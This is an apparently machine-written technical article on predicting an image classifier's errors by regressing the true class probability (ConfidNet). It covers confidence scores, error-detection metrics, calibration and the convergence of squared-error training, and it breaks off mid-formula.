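# Predicting a Classifier's Errors by Regressing the Probability of the True Class

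## Softmax confidence, true class probability and how error detection is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of K fixed classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of tissue on a microscope slide. Even a good classifier gets some pictures wrong, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones. Error detection, also called misclassification detection or failure prediction, is the task of scoring each answer so that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. A hospital or car maker can then respond to a low score by sending the picture to a person, switching to another sensor or raising an alarm. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed producing this score with a second neural network, trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

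That probability comes from the classifier's last step. For each class k the final layer computes a number z_k, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest p_k.

A system that may decline to answer performs selective classification, also called classification with a reject option. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g is a rule that keeps an answer when its confidence score reaches a threshold δ and rejects it otherwise. Because f doesn't change, the classifier makes as many mistakes as before, and only the ranking of its answers by confidence can improve. Some medical triage systems already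 work this way, according to *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), with the software handling the cases it scores highly and doctors handling the rest.

### The largest probability and the true one

The obvious score is one the classifier has already computed, namely the probability of the class it chose. This is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP (Corbière and colleagues call it maximum class probability, MCP, and other papers write MSR):

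MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x)

MSP requires no extra computation, but it uses the largest probability whether or not that probability belongs to the correct class. With K classes, it can never fall below 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes. The exponential in the softmax also magnifies small differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993.

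*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that the mean MSP of wrong answers was 86% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 66% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. A system that accepts every answer whose MSP exceeds a seemingly safe threshold will therefore accept many errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still describes this as the main danger in deployed vision models.

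Now take a single photograph of a cat. The classifier gives dog 0.6, cat 0.3 and everything else 0.1, so it answers "dog", and MSP is 0.6. The true class probability, TCP, is the entry for the correct class y:

TCP(x, y) = p_y(x)

In this example, TCP is the entry for cat, 0.3. If the photograph had shown a dog and produced the same three numbers, MSP and TCP would both be 0.6. The two scores are equal whenever the classifier is correct and differ when it makes an error. The difference is largest on confident errors, where MSP is most misleading, because an error made with probability 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the true class.

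Corbière and colleagues use a similar pair of outputs to criticise entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A correct answer with probabilities 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01 has the same entropy as an incorrect one with the first two swapped. The same criticism applies to MSP and to any other score that depends only on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which classes they belong to.

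Computing TCP requires the label y, which isn't available when the classifier is in use. Oracle TCP is the value computed with the label. Predicted TCP is an estimate of that value, made from the image alone by a second network, the confidence network (ConfidNet in the original work), which is trained on labelled examples. Corbière and colleagues plot oracle TCP for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the correct and incorrect answers form two almost separate groups. This separation is a good reason to want TCP, but it isn't evidence that a network can predict it, because oracle TCP is computed from the label, which the network doesn't have when it makes a prediction.

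### Scoring the scores

Suppose a classifier has answered five test pictures, and some confidence score, whichever it may be, has put the answers in this order:

| Score | Answer | Coverage when keeping answers down to this row | Error rate among the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct | 20% | 0 |
| 0.8 | correct | 40% | 0 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | correct | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

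The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. Five of them are in the right order, and the exception is the correct answer at 0.6, which scores below the wrong one at 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.923 for MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong, which means about one pair in thirteen was in the wrong order.

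AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve, treating errors as the positive class. It is computed by flagging answers one at a time, starting from the lowest score. The answer at 0.4 is wrong, so flagging it gives a precision (the share of flagged answers that are errors) of 1 and a recall (the share of errors flagged) of 1/2. Flagging the correct answer at 0.6 lowers precision to 1/2. Flagging the wrong answer at 0.7 then raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1. Averaging the precision at the two points where an error was flagged gives (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6. This matches the AUROC only by coincidence. The two measures have different chance levels, and the chance level for AUPR-Error is the error rate, here 2/5.

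AUROC and AUPR-Error can differ widely for the same classifier. On MNIST, where the classifier got 1.7% of the test set wrong, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 97% for MSP but an AUPR-Error of only 48%. When errors are that rare, a modest number of correct predictions with low scores barely changes AUROC but is enough to outnumber the errors among the flagged cases. This is why Corbière and colleagues treat AUPR-Error as their main measure. However, AUPR-Error also rises when errors are more common. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUROC of MSP fell from 93% to 87%, while its AUPR-Error rose from 43% to 62% because there were four times as many errors to find.

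A third measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate. Corbière's thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), counts correct answers as the positives, so the rate is the share of wrong answers that pass a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct ones. Lower is better. The table has only three correct answers, so keeping 95% means keeping all three, which puts the threshold at 0.6. One of the two errors also passes, so the rate is 50%.

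The last two columns of the table are measures from selective classification. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk is zero at 40% coverage and 1/3 at 60%. It falls to 1/4 at 80% because the next answer added is correct. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives a larger example, in which a CIFAR-100 classifier errs on about 29% of all images but on about 6% of the half with the highest MSP.

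They summarise the whole curve by its area, AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. For the five answers it is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5)/5, or about 0.197. Lower is better. (The definition in Corbière's thesis mistakenly reverses this.) A perfect ranking would put both errors at the bottom, but its AURC would still be 0.13 because full coverage includes them. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder excess AURC, here about 0.067.

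Because of that unavoidable part, raw AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers. Bernhardt and colleagues give the example of an ensemble, several classifiers whose outputs are averaged, which may well have a lower risk-coverage curve than a single model merely because it makes fewer mistakes. Sources disagree on how far other measures avoid this problem. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers, finds that AUROC largely cancels out differences in accuracy. Corbière's thesis rules out direct comparison between models on any of the error-detection measures, because each model makes different mistakes and the detection problem therefore differs too. This disagreement matters little when MSP and predicted TCP score the same fixed classifier, but a good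 deal when a rival method changes the answers as well as the scores.

### Calibration is a different property

A score is calibrated when its values match observed frequencies. If a classifier gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.7, about 70 of them should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). With answers grouped into bins by confidence, ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

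None of the measures in the previous section depends on calibration. If all five scores in the table are divided by ten, the top answer's confidence becomes 0.09, which makes no sense as a probability, but the order is the same, so AUROC is still 5/6 and AURC is still 0.197. Bernhardt and colleagues showed the same thing by simulating two models with identical answers, one perfectly calibrated and the other with its confidence squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1. Over 10,000 simulated answers, the ECE was 0.02 for the calibrated model and 0.45 for the squeezed one, but the AUROC was 0.82 for both. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and have scores that don't help find its errors, for example if it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

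Better calibration therefore need not improve error detection. The standard way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T chosen on held-out data. Corbière and colleagues and Bernhardt and colleagues both say that this leaves the ranking of confidence scores unchanged, which is always true for two classes but not for three or more. For example, suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, and another has 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01. MSP ranks the first image slightly higher, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.44 and 0.49, which reverses the order. Still, T is chosen to fit the probabilities, and there is no general reason why such reversals should rank correct predictions higher.

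Predicted TCP is not a calibrated probability that the classifier is right, although *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes ConfidNet's output as calibrated. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.6 to dog, 0.3 to cat and 0.1 to other for each of 100 images, of which 70 show dogs and 30 show cats. It is right on 70% of them, but their average TCP is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. A network that predicted this average perfectly would understate the classifier's accuracy by 19 percentage points, though its output could still be a good score for ranking predictions.

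### Earlier confidence models

The reject option is much older than deep learning. Corbière and colleagues trace it to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and Geifman and colleagues credit a 1995 paper by Cordella and others with first using a neural network's own output values to decide what to reject. Hendrycks and Gimpel supplied a common test for MSP, with standard tasks and measures across vision, language and speech, though they did not invent the method. MSP became the baseline that later methods had to beat.

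Earlier researchers also trained separate models to judge another model's answers, mostly outside computer vision. In speech recognition, *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* (Gillick, Ito and Young) defined confidence as the probability that a recognised word is correct, and estimated it by combining several predictor scores in a generalised linear model. *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues, 1997) combined such scores with a neural network.

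Machine translation followed a few years later. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, trained small neural networks to estimate whether a translation model's prediction was correct, using the model's own probabilities and features of the context as inputs. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, extended the work to whole sentences as well as single words, on Chinese-to-English data. They had to try several definitions of a correct translation because it is not obvious what makes one correct, a difficulty that image classification mostly avoids.

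These translation systems learned from a binary target, correct or incorrect. Corbière and colleagues also used a separate model, but they attached it to the internal features of a deep classifier and trained it to predict the true class probability (TCP), a number between 0 and 1.

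## How the confidence network is trained

ConfidNet learns from a classifier that has already been trained. Corbière and colleagues trained theirs in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. They then froze the classifier's weights so that later training would not change its answers. This also keeps the training target fixed, because TCP comes from the classifier's output.

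The next step is to run every labelled image through the frozen classifier and record its TCP as the target. For the cat photograph that the classifier mistook for a dog, the target is 0.3. This requires no new annotation because the labels used to train the classifier are enough.

### The network and its loss

The confidence network doesn't start from pixels. The classifier's encoder has already turned the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the final classification layer only takes weighted sums of them to get the logits. ConfidNet reads the same penultimate features and passes them through five dense layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units before it. The last layer produces one number, a, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

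c = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

ConfidNet therefore has all the information the classifier uses to compute its probabilities. In principle it could reproduce MSP, and it can also give different scores to two images with the same softmax output but different features.

Cnam's *Practical session 4*, a programming exercise from the Paris institution where Corbière did his doctorate, gives the layer sizes of a ConfidNet for a small digit classifier. The network takes 120 features as input and has four layers of 400 units, followed by a fifth with a single output. It has about 530,000 weights, ten times as many as the classifier, so ConfidNet is a small addition only to large classifiers such as VGG-16, the sixteen-layer network used for CIFAR. ConfidNet may not need all five layers, since three were enough to beat MSP on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous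 Driving*.

Training minimises the mean squared difference between the output and TCP over N labelled images:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (c(x_n; θ) − TCP(x_n, y_n))²

Here θ stands for the weights of the five new layers, the only ones that change at this stage.

Suppose ConfidNet gives the cat photograph a score of 0.7. The target is 0.3, so the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. Its derivative with respect to the output is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is positive, so lowering the output reduces the error. The sigmoid's slope at this point is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the derivative with respect to a is 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.168. Subtracting this from the current value of a, 0.847, would lower the score to about 0.66. In practice the optimiser can't change a directly, so it adjusts the weights in all five layers to reduce a, which also lowers the scores of other images with similar features. If most of those are correctly classified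 dogs with targets near 0.9, training on them raises the cat photograph's score again.

The sigmoid weakens the correction for the worst misjudgements. With an output of 0.98 and a target of 0.02, the squared error is 0.92. But the sigmoid is almost flat there, so the derivative with respect to a is only 0.038, less than a quarter of the value for the cat.

Corbière's thesis describes training the confidence network for 100 passes through the data, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Corbière kept the version with the best AUPR-Error on validation images, so error detection affects which weights are chosen, although the loss only measures how accurately the network estimates TCP.

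### Too few errors to learn from

A good classifier gets nearly all its training images right, so most targets are close to 1 and few examples are errors. The error rate is higher on held-out images, but there are fewer of these images. The CIFAR-100 classifier of Corbière and colleagues was right on 95.56% of its 45,000 training images and 65.96% of its 5,000 validation images. That is roughly 2,000 errors in the training set and 1,700 in the validation set, so the choice of set hardly matters there. On MNIST, where accuracy exceeded 97% on both sets, the small validation set contained far fewer errors than the training set. Corbière and colleagues generally trained ConfidNet on the classifier's training set.

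Another remedy is to include errors more often in the training batches. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, worked with a classifier that identifies rāgas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second recordings. It made about one error for every eight correct answers. They trained a two-layer confidence network on batches of 64 examples, 20 of them errors, repeating errors as needed and giving extra weight to classes with few errors. With TCP as the target, AUPR-Error rose from 25% under ordinary training to 83%, while MSP scored 51%. They published this comparison for TCP on only one dataset, but it suggests that a confidence network with a sensible target can still do worse than MSP if errors are too rare in its training batches.

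### Fine-tuning a copy of the encoder

In the first stage, ConfidNet uses the features that the encoder learned for telling classes apart. In the second stage, Corbière and colleagues let the features change too. Retraining the original encoder would alter the classifier's predictions, so they made a copy with the same starting weights and trained it together with the five confidence layers, using the same squared-error loss. The original encoder and classification layers still supply the predictions and the TCP targets.

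The learning rate drops to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ and this stage lasts only a few passes through the data, so the copy changes only slightly. This stage also omits dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because the noise might push the copy too far from the original. Fine-tuning without dropout raised AUPR-Error on every dataset tested, while fine-tuning with dropout brought no improvement.

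Fine-tuning roughly doubles the computation at test time, because each image has to pass through two encoders. Without fine-tuning, the classifier and ConfidNet share one encoder, and the only extra work is five dense layers. Even with fine-tuning, ConfidNet takes much less computation than Monte Carlo dropout, a rival method that runs the classifier repeatedly with random units switched off and averages the results. Corbière's thesis used 100 runs per image for Monte Carlo dropout.

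### Accepting and rejecting answers

Once training is over, ConfidNet's output c serves as the confidence score that the system compares with the rejection threshold δ.

Corbière and colleagues show two SVHN digits. The classifier got one wrong, with an MSP of 0.60 and a ConfidNet score of 0.45, and the other right, with an MSP of 0.82 and a ConfidNet score of 0.89. Using the ConfidNet scores with a threshold of δ = 0.5, the system rejects the wrong answer and keeps the right one. The same threshold on MSP would have kept both, although an MSP threshold of 0.7 would also have separated them.

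The predicted score of 0.89 is too high. When the classifier is correct, as it is here, the true class probability (TCP) equals the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so the exact value is 0.82. TCP computed from the true label can never exceed MSP, but ConfidNet's prediction of TCP can, because its output isn't constrained by the classifier's probabilities.

ConfidNet does less well on another example in Corbière's thesis, a 3 that was classified as a 9. MSP was 0.93 and ConfidNet's score was 0.74, which is lower but still well above 0.5. Raising the threshold δ to 0.8 would catch this error but would also reject more correct answers. The user has to choose δ, for instance by finding the lowest value that keeps the error rate on labelled held-out images acceptable. A threshold chosen for MSP won't generally suit ConfidNet, because the two scores are distributed differently.

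### One score for each pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel in an image. For this task, the encoder produces a list of features at each position in a grid, but a dense layer expects a single list. Corbière and colleagues therefore replaced the dense layers with 1×1 convolutions, which compute the same kind of weighted sums separately at each position, using the same weights everywhere. The output is a confidence map with a score for each pixel, so a system can reject the predictions for one part of a street scene and accept the rest.

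The target is also a map, which holds the probability that the segmentation network gave to the correct class at each pixel. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and target maps. Each 360 × 480 road scene in the CamVid dataset supplies 172,800 targets, though neighbouring pixels are often right or wrong together and so add less information than separate photographs would. A 1×1 convolution uses only the features at its own position, but those features already summarise the surrounding area. The same group later added convolutions at several scales and an adversarial loss to adapt the method to new domains.

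### The closest alternatives

A confidence network could predict the classifier's cross-entropy loss instead of TCP. For a single image the two contain the same information:

loss = −log TCP, so TCP = exp(−loss)

Predicting TCP is not equivalent to predicting the loss, even though both rank images in the same order when the label is known. TCP values of 0.01 and 0.001 are almost the same, but the corresponding losses are 4.6 and 6.9, so training with squared error on the loss puts much more weight on distinguishing bad errors from even worse ones. The predicted rankings can also differ. Suppose one group of similar images always has a TCP of 0.3, and another has 0.6 half the time and 0.05 the other half. If a network can't tell the images within a group apart, its best prediction is the group average. The second group has a higher average TCP (0.325 against 0.3) but also a higher average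 loss (1.75 against 1.20), so a network predicting TCP and one predicting the loss would rank the two groups in opposite orders.

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, predicted the loss on unlabelled images to choose which ones people should annotate. They trained the predictor alongside the main network, whose losses shrank as it learned. With squared error, the predictor mostly followed this change of scale, so they trained it to rank pairs of images by loss instead. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, found that joint training also made the shared encoder's features worse, because the two objectives conflicted. They froze the classifier, as ConfidNet does in its first stage. They could then compute the features once and store them, which made training up to 180 times faster. The same shortcut would work for ConfidNet until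 fine-tuning begins, when the features start to change.

The entropy of a classifier's probabilities also serves as its own estimate of its loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (*When does a predictor know its own loss?*, 2025) proved that a second model can improve on this estimate only when the classifier is not multicalibrated, meaning its probabilities are systematically off for some identifiable group of inputs.

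A simpler target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the older translation work. This is more direct because the ideal output is the probability that the answer is correct, which is what error detection requires. But it gives the same label to a near miss with a TCP of 0.45 and an error with a TCP of 0.01. Corbière and colleagues suggest that TCP's finer detail helps when errors are few, and TCP did better than right-or-wrong labels in their tests.

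DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, had no explicit confidence target. They added a confidence output c to the classifier and trained both together, mainly to detect images unlike the training data. During training, the classifier can buy hints. Its probabilities p are replaced by c·p + (1 − c)·y, where y puts probability 1 on the correct class, and a low c incurs a penalty. For one image with TCP equal to t, the total loss is

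−log(c·t + 1 − c) − λ log c

where λ sets the price of a hint. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − t)), or 1 if that is smaller. With λ = 0.5, the cat photograph's TCP of 0.3 gives c = 0.48, and any TCP of 2/3 or more gives c = 1. So on each labelled example this method also pushes confidence up with TCP, though only to a ceiling. The practical difference is that the classifier is learning at the same time and can use hints to avoid difficult examples. DeVries and Taylor therefore gave hints on only half of each batch and kept adjusting λ, because c otherwise tended to drift to 1 for every image. They too ran short of errors once the network had fitted its training set, and used heavy image distortions to create more.

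## What the mathematics says about the target

Corbière and colleagues give two guarantees for oracle TCP. For a classifier with K classes:

- if TCP is above 1/2, the classifier's answer is right;
- if TCP is below 1/K, the answer is wrong.

Both guarantees hold because the probabilities add up to 1. If the true class has more than 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so none of them can have the largest probability and the classifier must have chosen the true class. K probabilities that add up to 1 average 1/K, so the largest is at least 1/K. A true class with less than 1/K therefore can't have the largest probability, and the classifier must have chosen another class.

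The journal version by Corbière and colleagues adds the condition that the example is "properly labelled". If an annotator has labelled a photograph of a dog as a cat, and a three-class classifier gives dog a probability of 0.9, TCP is at most 0.1. That is below 1/3, so the correct answer counts as an error under the second guarantee.

Neither guarantee covers values between 1/K and 1/2. With three classes, an image of class 1 might get probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), so the classifier is right and TCP is 0.40. An image of class 2 might get (0.55, 0.42, 0.03). The classifier wrongly answers class 1, but TCP is 0.42, so any threshold that accepts the correct answer for the first image also accepts this error.

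With K classes, correct answers can have any TCP from 1/K to 1 and errors can have any TCP from 0 up to 1/2, so the two ranges overlap between 1/K and 1/2. Singh and colleagues, who later designed a target without this overlap, point out that it widens with the number of classes. Its width is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.40 for ten and 0.49 for a hundred, so most of the widening happens by ten.

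Corbière and colleagues suggest that the overlap on CIFAR-10 was so small because modern networks are overconfident. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because a correct answer's TCP equals its MSP and can fall in the shared range only if it is 1/2 or less. If a classifier always gives its chosen class a probability above 1/2, the TCP is above 1/2 for every correct answer and below 1/2 for every error, however many classes there are.

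### Separation that comes from the label

That argument doesn't depend on how accurate the classifier is. For example, a classifier might predict coin tosses from photographs of the coin taken before each toss, always giving its answer a probability of 0.9 and being right half the time. Oracle TCP is then 0.9 for every right answer and 0.1 for every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But the photographs contain no information about the outcome, so no score computed from them can be expected to have an AUROC above 0.5.

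A histogram of oracle TCP would show just as impressive a separation between errors and correct predictions for this classifier as for a good one. A confidence network can recover that separation from real images only to the extent that errors leave traces in the features. Motion blur may be such a trace, but an error on an image that looks just like hundreds of correctly classified ones may leave none. If two images have the same features and different labels, their TCPs differ, but the confidence network has to give them the same score.

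### What squared error converges to

The derivation that follows is original rather than taken from a published paper, and so are the worked examples that build on it.

Write q_k(x) for the real chance that an image with features x belongs to class k, and p_k(x) for the softmax probability of that class. The classifier is frozen, so images with the same features all have the same p_1, …, p_K. Only the label varies, and TCP equals p_k with chance q_k. Its average is therefore

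m(x) = q_1(x) p_1(x) + … + q_K(x) p_K(x)

If the network outputs a score c for these images, its expected squared error is

E[(c − TCP)²] = (c − m)² + Var(TCP)

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best output is c = m. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on TCP therefore converges to

c*(x) = Σ_k q_k(x) p_k(x)

The hundred dog-or-cat images in the first section are an example. The real chances of the two classes are 0.7 and 0.3, and their softmax probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, so the average probability of the true class is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51.

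The q_k in this formula describe the images that the confidence network trains on. A classifier is usually right more often on its own training images than on new ones, as the CIFAR-100 classifier was, so a confidence network trained on the same images learns chances that are too favourable to the classifier. This harms the ranking if the classifier has memorised some kinds of image more thoroughly than others, but not if the bias is similar for all images.

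### The score to aim for

For a fixed classifier, the best way to decide which answers to keep is to keep those with the lowest conditional risk, breaking ties at the threshold at random if necessary. When all errors are equally serious, conditional risk is the true probability that the answer is wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that this rule is optimal whether the user sets a penalty for each rejection, sets a maximum error rate and keeps as many answers as possible, or sets a minimum coverage and makes as few errors as possible.

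Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) reached the same rule in *DOCTOR* by treating error detection as a statistical test of whether an answer is right or wrong. The most powerful test rejects an answer when its actual odds of being wrong exceed a threshold.

The ideal score is therefore the real chance that the answer is right, which is q_k for the chosen class, or any score that ranks images in the same order. A network trained with squared error on labels of 1 for right and 0 for wrong converges to this chance, by the same derivation as above. Franc and colleagues prove that regressing the classifier's loss gives a consistent estimate, which approaches the ideal ranking as the data grow.

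Granese and colleagues are more pessimistic, and say that the chance of error cannot in general be learned from training samples. Each image comes with only one label, rather than repeated draws from its true label probabilities, and a good classifier makes few errors to learn from. The two positions are compatible because consistency describes what happens with unlimited data, while the objection concerns the amounts people have in practice.

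What TCP training converges to is not quite the ideal score. Splitting the sum into the chosen class ŷ and the rest gives

c* = q_ŷ p_ŷ + Σ_{k≠ŷ} q_k p_k

The first term is the actual chance of being right multiplied by MSP. The second term raises the score for near misses, where the classifier predicts the wrong class but gives the true class substantial probability. The ideal score would include neither the multiplication by MSP nor the second term. Right-or-wrong labels are therefore the better target with unlimited data, and any advantage of TCP must come from how it performs with limited data.

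There is a good case for training on TCP instead of right-or-wrong labels. If the classifier makes no errors on the training set, every such label is 1, and a network trained on them learns to output a constant, which is useless for ranking. TCP equals MSP on all of these images, so a network trained on TCP learns to reproduce MSP, which is already a decent score. If the classifier makes a few errors, training on them moves the network's output away from MSP on similar images. Corbière and colleagues compare learning from TCP to knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger network's probabilities instead of plain labels.

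### A calibrated classifier leaves nothing to gain

Now suppose the softmax probabilities are exactly right, so that q_k(x) = p_k(x) for every class and every x. This is a much stronger condition than a low ECE, which only compares averages over answers of similar confidence. The learned score becomes the sum of squared softmax probabilities:

c*(x) = Σ_k p_k(x)²

This is the quantity behind DOCTOR, a score that Granese and colleagues designed for use without any training. They call the sum g and reject an answer when

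(1 − g) / g > γ

for a threshold γ. The ratio falls as g rises, so ranking answers by g amounts to the same thing. The numerator, 1 − g, is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the softmax probabilities would disagree. A second version of DOCTOR puts 1 − MSP in place of 1 − g, and ranks answers exactly as MSP does. So if the classifier is calibrated in this strong sense, a five-layer confidence network trained on unlimited data ends up computing something that takes one line of code.

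With two classes, g = p² + (1 − p)², where p is MSP. This increases with p once p is at least 1/2, so DOCTOR and MSP rank answers identically. With three classes they can disagree:

| Softmax probabilities | Real chance of being right | MSP | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.457 |

The second answer is more likely to be right but has the lower learned score. The true class still has a probability of 0.40 when the first answer is wrong, but only 0.19 when the second is wrong. This raises the first answer's learned score by enough to outweigh the small difference in MSP. For a calibrated classifier, MSP is the ideal score, so it ranks the two answers correctly, and predicted TCP can at best match it.

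The ranking errors are largest among the least confident answers. With a hundred classes, an answer with a 60% chance of being right can outrank one with a 72% chance if the remaining 40% is all on one class and the remaining 28% is spread evenly over the other 99. An answer with a 90% chance can outrank a better one only if the difference is at most about half a percentage point.

Granese and colleagues also prove bounds on the real chance of error, P_e, in terms of g:

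1 − √g − Δ ≤ P_e ≤ 1 − g + Δ

Here Δ = 2√(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the softmax probabilities are from the true probabilities. For a calibrated classifier, Δ is zero. The bounds then put the first answer's probability of error between 0.28 and 0.48 and the second's between 0.32 and 0.54. The true values are 0.40 and 0.38, so the bounds hold, but they are too wide to show which answer is more likely to be wrong.

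They report that DOCTOR nevertheless outperformed MSP on image and sentiment-analysis datasets. If so, the gain must have come from the classifiers' miscalibration, because nothing outperforms MSP when a classifier is calibrated.

### Confidence that is wrong in some places and not others

Take two kinds of input that both get softmax probabilities of (0.95, 0.05). For the first kind these are the real chances. For the second, the real chances are (0.70, 0.30), so the classifier is overconfident. MSP is 0.95 for both and can't distinguish them. The learned scores are

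0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

which puts them in the right order. This is the main way in which predicting TCP can improve on MSP, even with unlimited data.

The improvement depends on the confidence network having features that distinguish the two kinds of input. Entropy and DOCTOR use only the softmax probabilities, so they produce a tie, as MSP does. DOCTOR's bounds don't help either, because Δ is about 1.6 for the overconfident inputs and the bounds allow any probability of error from 0 to 1.

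Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the accuracy lost to a bad order the ranking error. At a given coverage, it is the accuracy of the best possible selection of answers minus the accuracy of the answers actually kept. Suppose the two kinds of input are equally common and the system keeps half of its answers. With MSP it has to choose at random, and 82.5% of the kept answers are right. With the learned score it keeps only answers to the first kind, and 95% are right. The ranking error is therefore 12.5 percentage points for MSP and zero for the learned score. Recalibration that preserves the order can't reduce this error, so Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores that use the network's features, such as ConfidNet.

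Overconfidence alone doesn't make the MSP rank inputs in the wrong order. For that, the confidence has to be wrong to different degrees for different inputs. If the classifier were right on 70% of inputs with an MSP of 0.95, and on proportionately fewer of those with lower MSPs, the order would still be correct. This is why the overconfident model simulated by Bernhardt and colleagues detected errors as well as the calibrated one.

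For two classes the learned score has a simple form. With p for MSP and q for the real chance of being right,

c* = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2

Among answers with the same MSP (above 1/2), the score rises with q, as error detection requires. When MSP ranks two answers correctly, predicted TCP ranks them the same way, as long as each has at least an even chance of being correct. If one answer has both a higher p and a higher q than the other, both factors in the formula are larger, and so is the score.

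But regressing the true-class probability doesn't always correct a wrong MSP ranking. Suppose one answer has an MSP of 0.60 and is right 90% of the time, and another has an MSP of 0.95 and is right 70% of the time. Their learned scores are 0.58 and 0.68, so the less reliable answer still ranks higher. A network trained on right-or-wrong labels would converge to 0.90 and 0.70.

### When the classifier is almost certain

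These distortions shrink as the softmax probabilities approach 0 and 1. If the answer is right, TCP equals MSP, which is 1 − MSP away from a label of 1. If the answer is wrong, the true class gets at most what the chosen class leaves over, so TCP is at most 1 − MSP away from a label of 0. Either way,

|TCP − right-or-wrong label| ≤ 1 − MSP

Averaging over the labels gives the same limit on the difference between the learned score and the actual probability that the classifier is right. For an image with an MSP of 0.99, the two differ by at most 0.01.

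An extremely overconfident classifier therefore turns TCP into a right-or-wrong label, and the learned score into the ideal one. The explanations that Corbière and colleagues give for TCP's success conflict here, because overconfidence reduces the overlap between correct answers and errors but also leaves less of the finer detail that is supposed to make TCP easier to learn from than a binary label. Targets of 0.99 and 0.999 still preserve the order of MSP, but a difference of 0.009 contributes almost nothing to a squared error. The detail that matters in training comes from images on which the classifier is less confident.

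### When a loss can be predicted at all

The overconfident example is an instance of a more general result. Gollakota and colleagues ask when a second model can predict a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own probabilities do. They consider two classes, y = 0 and y = 1, and write p for the probability the classifier gives to y = 1. The loss ℓ must lie between 0 and 1 and be proper, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. Squared loss, (y − p)², is a standard example.

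The classifier's own estimate of its loss, H(p), is the average loss it would incur if labels followed its probabilities. For squared loss, this is p(1 − p). The advantage of a loss predictor f is how much lower its mean squared error in estimating the loss is than that of H(p).

The other ingredient is multicalibration error. It is the largest value of

|E[(y − p) w]|

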